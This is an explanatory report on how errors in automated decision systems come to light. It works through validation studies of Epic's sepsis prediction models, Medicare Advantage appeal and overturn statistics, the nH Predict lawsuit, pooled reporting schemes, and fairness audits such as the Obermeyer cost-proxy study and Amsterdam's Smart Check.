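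Even the AUROC of 0.63 may overstate the model's accuracy, because some inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. For example, an order for antibiotics can raise the score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested how well version 1 worked before clinicians had acted. The study included 77,000 patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The AUROC was 0.62 for all scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 for scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that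 it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers excluded everything after the start of treatment.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found late alerts in a study of 145,885 visits in Houston in 2023. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. When the researchers counted sepsis at any time during the visit, the figure for the same alerts was 31.4%.

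*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest results came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, while one of the best came from a hospital where 4% did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about another. Patel and colleagues found a higher AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's index of patients' general deterioration, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

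These figures don't measure whether the alerts helped patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But that study compared outcomes before and after the alerts began, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis may have found more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

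### Version 2 and the choice of measure

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Its developers had addressed several criticisms of version 1, and hospitals can tune the new version on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, which had each already tuned it. To compare the systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

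| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC, whole visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, whole visit | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value, next four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| High scores to check per case in the next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same visits, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 0.07 to 0.14. The threshold needed to flag 60% of cases varied across hospitals from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

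MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet four in five of the patients flagged there did not have sepsis, because sepsis is rare. Out of 10,000 visits, about 180 involve sepsis, and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,820, which produces about 390 false alarms. In a hospital with less sepsis, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags even if the AUROC were the same.

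The figures for the next four hours are much lower because each score counts separately. If a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, that score is correct when measured over the whole visit but a false alarm when measured over the next four hours. The whole-visit figures may be suitable if the hospital only wants to put the patient on a watch list, but a nurse who has to decide whether to call a doctor now needs the four-hour figures.

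*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters within a single group of patients. The researchers tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston while it ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. Their first analysis counted each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the entire stay. The AUROC was 0.86. Their second analysis took the highest recent score every hour and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from six to 24.

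Counting each patient once overstates the model's performance for two reasons. It ignores false alarms that occurred more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had short stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it), which left little time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated a hospital that muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute the correct warning that would have followed it.

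The figure of 0.62 is probably too low for hospitals that tune the model, because the hospitals studied had not tuned it. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours when they judged each score separately, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours using the same approach. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour after admission. This may have lowered their figure, because the average gave no credit for higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins.

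A model's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran a tuned version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, during 198,494 visits in 2024. They found 5,832 cases (AUROC 0.89) with Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, 3,881 cases (AUROC 0.85) with one designed for public health surveillance, and 2,366 cases (AUROC 0.94) with one based on the rules for hospital quality reports. The model's scores were the same under all three definitions, so a hospital that changed only its definition could believe that its model had improved or deteriorated.

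Dutta and colleagues checked the AUROC week by week and found no drift. But at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Drift monitoring detects changes in performance, so it would not flag a false alarm rate that is constantly high.

### Why the weakness went unseen

Nurses and doctors saw version 1's alerts every day and could notice that many were wrong. But false alarms are normal for sepsis models, and a single one doesn't show that a model is worse than it should be. If one model's alerts are right 12% of the time and another's 25%, staff see mostly false alarms from both. Nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause the model only after alerts suddenly surged in 2020.

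Missed cases were harder to notice because the model sends no alert when it gives a patient with sepsis a low score. If a doctor recognises the sepsis anyway, the hospital records a treated case, and nobody learns of the model's mistake unless someone later compares diagnoses with scores. If no doctor recognises it, even a validation study may miss it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that this left out untreated cases. An untreated sepsis patient with a low score would therefore count as a correct result for the model. If 10 of every 100 sepsis patients went untreated and the model flagged none of them, a measured sensitivity of 60% would really be 54%.

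The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model flagged about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

Epic's own tests of version 1 could not have revealed the problem clearly because they used different labels. The company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, concluded that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A score that rises as the doctor orders antibiotics does well on such a test but is little use to the doctor. Singh thought Epic had chosen an imprecise definition that was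 not clinically meaningful, rather than made an error in its analysis.

Version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition and depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to recognise the sepsis, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop when they used only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics were ordered. However, the AUROC was only 0.75 for scores from before the first lactic acid test, which is another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

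The newer label may still be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before onset under the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, version 2's median warning came 1.9 hours before that onset, which would be about five hours too late by the clinicians' standard. The comparison is rough, because clinicians reading a selected case may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

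More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, according to figures that Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. Version 2 was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals. Some organisations may be getting better results from version 1 than Michigan did, since its AUROC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems in the 2026 study, but they would have to test it on their own patients to know.

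## What appeals and complaints reveal about automated decisions

People whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment, or whose bank refuses them a loan, can sometimes appeal, unlike a patient with a wrong sepsis score. An appeal is the closest equivalent in decision systems to a chatbot's thumbs-down, because it comes from the person affected and concerns one decision. It can also provide more information, since someone then reviews the case and upholds or reverses the decision. But appealing takes far more effort than a click, and many people never do it.

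### What has to happen before an appeal

To appeal a wrong decision, people must know about it, know the reason for it, suspect that it is wrong, and have the time and money to contest it. If 60% of wrongly refused people met the first condition, and 60% of those who met each condition also met the next, about 13% would appeal.

Any of these conditions can fail. A job applicant whom a ranking system places 300th may never hear back. A borrower may read that her credit history is too short and assume that the bank is right. A patient recovering from a fracture may be too ill to fill in forms. Patients have an advantage over borrowers because their doctors can appeal for them. A doctor knows the case, holds the records and may have seen the same insurer refuse the same treatment before.

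### Rights to notice and explanation

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B help with the first two conditions. A lender must normally tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or says the applicant can ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice when a lender, employer or insurer turns someone down because of a consumer report, such as a credit history. This notice gives the name of the company that supplied the report, and the person can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

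Notices that give the reasons for a decision are good at exposing wrong data but much worse at exposing a faulty model. An applicant who reads that her income is too low can check whether the bank recorded it correctly. If the model gives too much weight to short job histories, she will read that her job history is short, which she already knows, but not that the model gave it too much weight.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view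 and contest the decision.

The word "solely" limits this right, because a bank could avoid it by having an employee sign off on each of a model's refusals. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person helps make. It applies to certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. When an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, people significantly affected by it can ask for an explanation if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not give people a right to appeal.

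Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. A separate article requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that duty, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal did not list Article 86 for postponement. But people can make little use of the right to an explanation if they do not know that a system was used on them, and the right is hard to enforce before the definition of "high-risk" applies.

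UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing by a large US health insurer, explains that patients in skilled nursing facilities receive a notice when their Medicare coverage is ending, but get the detailed explanation only if they appeal. They therefore have to decide whether the decision looks wrong before they have seen the full reasons for it.

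### Four million denials

The best public figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed the insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

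In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. About 73% of the denials were complete refusals. In the rest, the insurer approved only part of the request, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. The overturn rate, meaning the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed in whole or in part, was 80.7%.

These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. Insurers do not have to report which decisions involved AI, although a bill before Congress would require them to. The figures illustrate what appeals can reveal in general, but they cannot be used to tell whether AI makes more mistakes than people.

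The overturn rate covers only the denials that someone appealed. Even if every reversal marks an error and every upheld denial was correct, an overturn rate of four in five does not mean that four in five of all denials were wrong.

| Denials in 2024 | Approximate number | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 380,000 | Yes |
| Appealed and upheld | 91,000 | No |
| Never appealed | 3,630,000 | Unknown |

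If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, the insurers made 380,000 errors, and the error rate is

0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%.

If every one of them was wrong, only the 91,000 upheld denials were correct, and the error rate is

1 − 0.115 × 0.193 = 97.8%.

The appeal records are consistent with any figure in between. As with selective labels in lending, the gap exists because the records contain an answer for only some of the cases.

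The error rate would equal the overturn rate only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, unappealed denials will be wrong less often. If 20% of those were wrong, for example, the overall error rate would be 27%. But some people may not appeal because they are very ill or do not understand the denial letter, and their denials could be wrong just as often as appealed ones.

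Appeals rose from 2019 to 2024 without a large drop in their success rate, which suggests that many unappealed denials would also be overturned on appeal. Patients and doctors appealed 75 of every 1,000 denials in 2019 and 115 in 2024, and insurers overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year of that period. If patients and doctors had been appealing only the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been much weaker and lowered the overturn rate, so most of them probably succeeded too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of requests and the insurers' rules also changed over those years.

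The assumption that a reversal marks an error is also doubtful, because the original request may have lacked the necessary paperwork, as KFF points out. If missing paperwork explained half of the reversals, excluding them from the insurer's errors would reduce the lower limit to 4.6%. Those patients would still have waited for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover. The insurer may also wrongly uphold denials. If all the upheld denials were wrong as well as the reversed ones, the upper limit would be 100%.

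A low overturn rate isn't reliable evidence of good decisions either. Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, had the lowest overturn rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. It also had the lowest appeal rate, so its records provide even less evidence about its errors. The table shows the same calculation for Kaiser and for traditional Medicare, where the government itself reviews a much smaller set of requests.

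| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Kaiser (Medicare Advantage), 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% to 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% |

Insurers with very different denial rates can also issue similar numbers of denials per member. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine treatments can have a low denial rate just because it approves nearly all of those requests.

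People also appeal only decisions that go against them. Nobody appeals when an insurer agrees to pay for an unnecessary scan, so appeal records contain no information about wrong approvals. An insurer that adjusted its system only in response to appeals would tend to make it more lenient, whether or not it had been too strict.

An insurer could narrow the range considerably by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials. If they checked 400 and found 30% wrong, the overall error rate would be about 36%, with a margin of error of four percentage points. The doctors could work from the medical records, because they would be judging whether each treatment met the criteria for cover.

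Loan appeals are less informative, because a second reader can correct a wrong income figure but cannot tell whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender does learn some outcomes from successful appeals. In the earlier example of a bank that refused 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, suppose 200 of those refused won an appeal and got a loan, and 180 of them repaid. The possible range for the share of all applicants who would repay would narrow only slightly, from between 57% and 97% to between 58.8% and 96.8%.

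### A lower overturn rate in newer figures

*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, August 2026) reports a Medicare Advantage overturn rate of only 67%. This does not necessarily mean that insurers overturned fewer denials than before. The new figure is for 2025, leaves out urgent requests, and covers only the six largest insurers, whose reports represent 69% of members. KFF also had to calculate it differently. Insurers had published percentages without the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership.

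That change alone could produce a large difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One decides 9,000 appeals and overturns 90% of the denials, and the other decides 1,000 and overturns 40%. Together they overturn 85% of appealed denials, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Kaiser may have affected the new average in a similar way. It overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, and if its members still appealed as rarely as in 2024, its membership gave it much more weight in that average than its share of appeals would have. Without the number of appeals, nobody can work out how much of the fall is real or repeat the calculation of the possible error rate.

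The same report gives overturn rates of 47% for Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage because an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, the overturn rate partly measures how seriously an insurer takes appeals, and an insurer could lower its rate by rejecting more appeals.

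### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

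The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of medical professionals, knew that it had a 90% error rate, and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Potter explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so it is an overturn rate. If both numbers are correct, people appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18 of those appeals. The error rate among all denials could then be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

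The 0.2% is also far below the 11.5% that KFF found across Medicare Advantage. The two figures may not be comparable, because KFF counted prior authorisation requests for all kinds of care, while the lawsuit largely concerns decisions to stop paying partway through a nursing facility stay.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and that they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also denies the allegations about the error rate and appeals.

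Even if this account is accurate, the tool could influence denials. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that care coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, but says they rely on their own clinical judgement. Suppose the tool predicts a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17. A patient whose own doctor expects a stay of 30 days could then lose cover on day 17, even if the physician who made the decision never saw the prediction. The plaintiffs also claim that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the tool's estimates, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

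The court may never decide how often the denials were wrong. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether UnitedHealth kept its written contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court can resolve that without deciding whether most of the denials were medically justified.

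The lawsuit has nevertheless given the plaintiffs access to information that no individual appeal would have produced. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' judgement (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth also had to produce records from its internal AI review board and evaluations of its care coordinators. Some of the documents date back to 2017. The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, and it left for later the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

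The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2019. Individual patients could not have seen this change. But naviHealth's staff and nH Predict arrived together, so we can't tell from the denial rate alone whether the tool caused the increase. We also can't tell whether the additional denials were wrong.

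ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the documents will not be publicly available, so the public may not learn much from them. The court has not yet ruled on whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients in a class action. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave them until 31 December to ask for this. Under its timetable, the case would be ready for trial in December 2027, more than five years after UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's care. In September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

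Lokken's case also shows why an upheld denial is weak evidence that the decision was correct. UnitedHealth Group states that people appealed on his behalf and admits that his later care was not covered. The Medicare Advantage calculation would count such a denial as correct, but his estate disputes that.

### Pooling individual reports

Appeals usually deal with one case at a time, so a hundred people can each win an appeal without anyone looking for a common cause. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to find such causes. People would report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator would analyse the reports together as they arrive, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organisation.

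This approach is modeled on the US government's system for reporting vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since some people would have fallen ill anyway, but investigators can check whether reports are unusually frequent for a particular vaccine. Analysis of such reports helped show that the risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

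The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks and other financial companies to those companies, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in it. A complaint can therefore help the person who made it without exposing the fault that caused it.

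Reporting can also be easier than appealing. One method that Dai and colleagues describe, designed to find groups that a system treats unfairly, requires only the reporter's demographic details. Applicants refused by a bank would only have to say that they believed it had treated them unfairly, without proving that it was wrong about them. The method tests the reports repeatedly as they accumulate and limits the chance of a false alarm.

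But, as with complaints about a chatbot, the number of reports depends partly on how willing people are to make them. Suppose a nonprofit receives reports of unfair treatment from 30 of a bank's 1,000 Black applicants and 45 of its 3,000 white applicants. Black applicants report at twice the rate, 3% compared with 1.5%. If Black applicants who are treated unfairly are at most 1.5 times as likely to report it as white applicants who are, then the rate of unfair treatment is at least a third higher for Black applicants. If they could be three times as likely to report it, the rate might be higher for white applicants. The method therefore requires an assumption about how far reporting rates can differ, and the reports alone are not enough to confirm it.

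An outside organisation may not know how many applicants there were. In the example, the 30 and 45 reports would be almost meaningless without the totals of 1,000 and 3,000, which only the bank may have. Reports to the vaccine system are easier to interpret because health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received.

False reports are another danger. People can organise a campaign against a company, as they do with bad reviews, or complain about decisions that were correct. Checking a random sample of reports would help estimate how many are false, but an outside organisation may lack the evidence to check them.

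Pooled reporting can also attract too few people, either because they do not know the system exists or because reporting is too much trouble. Low participation matters most for the silent failures that pooling is meant to find. Someone who never learns that an AI system rejected them cannot report it, so pooled reports depend on the same rights to be notified as appeals do.

Pooling data from individuals has already worked for some algorithms. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organise and led to legislation. But outside projects often struggle to get funding, and one browser extension for checking Uber drivers' pay no longer exists. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

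Regulators can avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to report totals. In 2025 Massachusetts ordered health insurers to supply detailed prior authorisation data for each type of treatment, including the number of requests. According to KFF, the state then banned prior authorisation for a wide range of services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved. Patients would not have appealed those approvals, so appeals data could not have shown the pattern.

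## What audits find that users and operators miss

An audit is a planned examination of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. Appeals and complaints begin with someone who suspects a mistake, but auditors can start without any complaint. They can also compare thousands of decisions that no applicant ever sees side by side.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar finances apply to a bank, and its model refuses 400 of the men and 500 of the women. Each refused woman sees only her own refusal. Even if she learned the totals, she could not tell whether she was one of the roughly 100 women who would have been approved at the men's rate. A loan officer who handled 20 applications from each group would see about eight refused men and ten refused women, a difference that could easily be chance. An audit of all 2,000 applications would find a gap of more than four standard errors,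 which is very unlikely to be chance.

The bank could find the gap by counting if it knew each applicant's sex and somebody decided to check. Operators often don't check. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

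### What auditors can learn with different kinds of access

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by how much of a system they can see. Outside researchers and users usually have "black-box" access, which shows them only inputs and outputs. A company's own staff may have "white-box" access to the model and its training data. Trusted outside auditors typically fall in between, with access to documents and some controlled tests.

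Auditors need only black-box access to run a paired test, in which they submit two cases that differ in one detail. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with one common among Americans of African descent. If the treatment recommendations are the same, the name is not a source of bias.

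In a hypothetical test of a hiring tool, auditors send 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool accepts both CVs in 300 pairs and rejects both in 140. It accepts only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 20. If the name made no difference, those last 60 pairs should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Because only the names differ, the auditors can conclude that the name affected the result.

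Auditors who change only the name on an application and find a small gap between women and men can't conclude that real female applicants do only slightly worse. The tool might also mark down career breaks, which are more common among women, and the test would miss this. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few things about a person are as easy to change as a name.

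Auditors need the operator's records to find out how real applicants fare. External validation, as in the hospital studies of Epic's sepsis model, is an audit that uses such records. Records can show how large a gap is but often not what caused it, and, as described earlier, they are incomplete wherever nobody observed an outcome. To find the cause, auditors may have to examine what the developers trained the model to predict and which examples they used.

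| Audit design | What auditors need | What they can establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test inputs | A way to submit cases | Whether changing one detail changes the output | How real applicants fare, and bias that enters through other details |
| Analysis of records | Decisions, people's groups and preferably outcomes | How large the gaps between groups are | The cause, and any outcomes nobody recorded |
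| Inspection of code and training data | The system itself | What the model predicts and how it learned to | The effect on people, unless auditors also have records |

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known audit of a decision system, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), combined records with knowledge of what the model predicted. It examined a widely used commercial risk score that affected millions of patients. Many US health systems use such scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs.

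The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers linked each score to medical records and insurance claims from the following year to see how ill each patient was and how much their care cost.

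They then asked whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, a score R is free of this kind of bias if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where Y is the outcome that matters and E is its average. The answer depended on the choice of Y. When Y was the cost of care, the two sides were similar, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. When Y was health, they were not. At the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%.

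The developer had trained the model to predict cost, which is easy to measure and rises with illness. But Black patients get less care for the same illness, so their care costs less. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (an average of 1.90, against 1.20), while their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). A model that predicted these costs perfectly would still give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

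Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score automatically selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias. They assumed, as health systems do, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. If some very sick patients gain little from extra appointments, the best selection could be different.

The researchers took their findings to the developer, which confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, and Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. If that measure also counted chronic conditions, part of the improvement followed directly from adding them to the target. Even so, the developer could have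 avoided much of the harm with data it could already obtain.

Neither patients nor hospitals were likely to find this fault without such an audit. Patients left out because of their scores received no refusal, so they had nothing to appeal. A hospital that compared the scores with later costs would have found them about equally accurate for both groups, because the model predicted costs, as its developer intended.

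### Why two sound audits can disagree

Obermeyer and colleagues had to choose a measure of fairness, and a different choice can reverse an audit's conclusion. In the COMPAS dispute described earlier, ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly marked people in each group as likely to reoffend, while the developer checked whether a given score meant the same risk in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues show that the auditing tool AVOIR can support either side's claim, depending on which definition of fairness its user enters.

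A hypothetical example with 100 defendants in each of two groups shows how both can be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high-risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Marked low-risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders marked high-risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

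The developer could point out that "high-risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. A critic could reply that people in group A who will not reoffend are three times as likely to get the label as those in the other group. More data would not settle this, because an imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ, as they do here (40% and 28%). The auditors have to decide which mistake matters more, and people who accept every number in the audit can still disagree about that.

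### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam made this choice openly and tested its model, Smart Check, accordingly. Smart Check predicted which welfare applications were worth investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. An investigator could demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home, so a wrong flag did harm even though it did not automatically lead to rejection.

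Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender, ethnic background or nationality, so changing only an applicant's nationality in a paired test would not have changed the score. But the 15 facts could be proxies for nationality, and analysis of the first version's results showed large differences.

| Measure, first version | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
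| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also more practical than the third because it requires the true answer only for people the model flagged, whom the city would investigate anyway. The third also requires it for people the model passed.

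The city got these results by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asking staff to reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the opposite cases.

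On the old applications, this removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect.

Between June and August 2023, the city used the new version on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city investigated more people than before, but its investigations were hardly any more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023, it announced that it would shelve the project.

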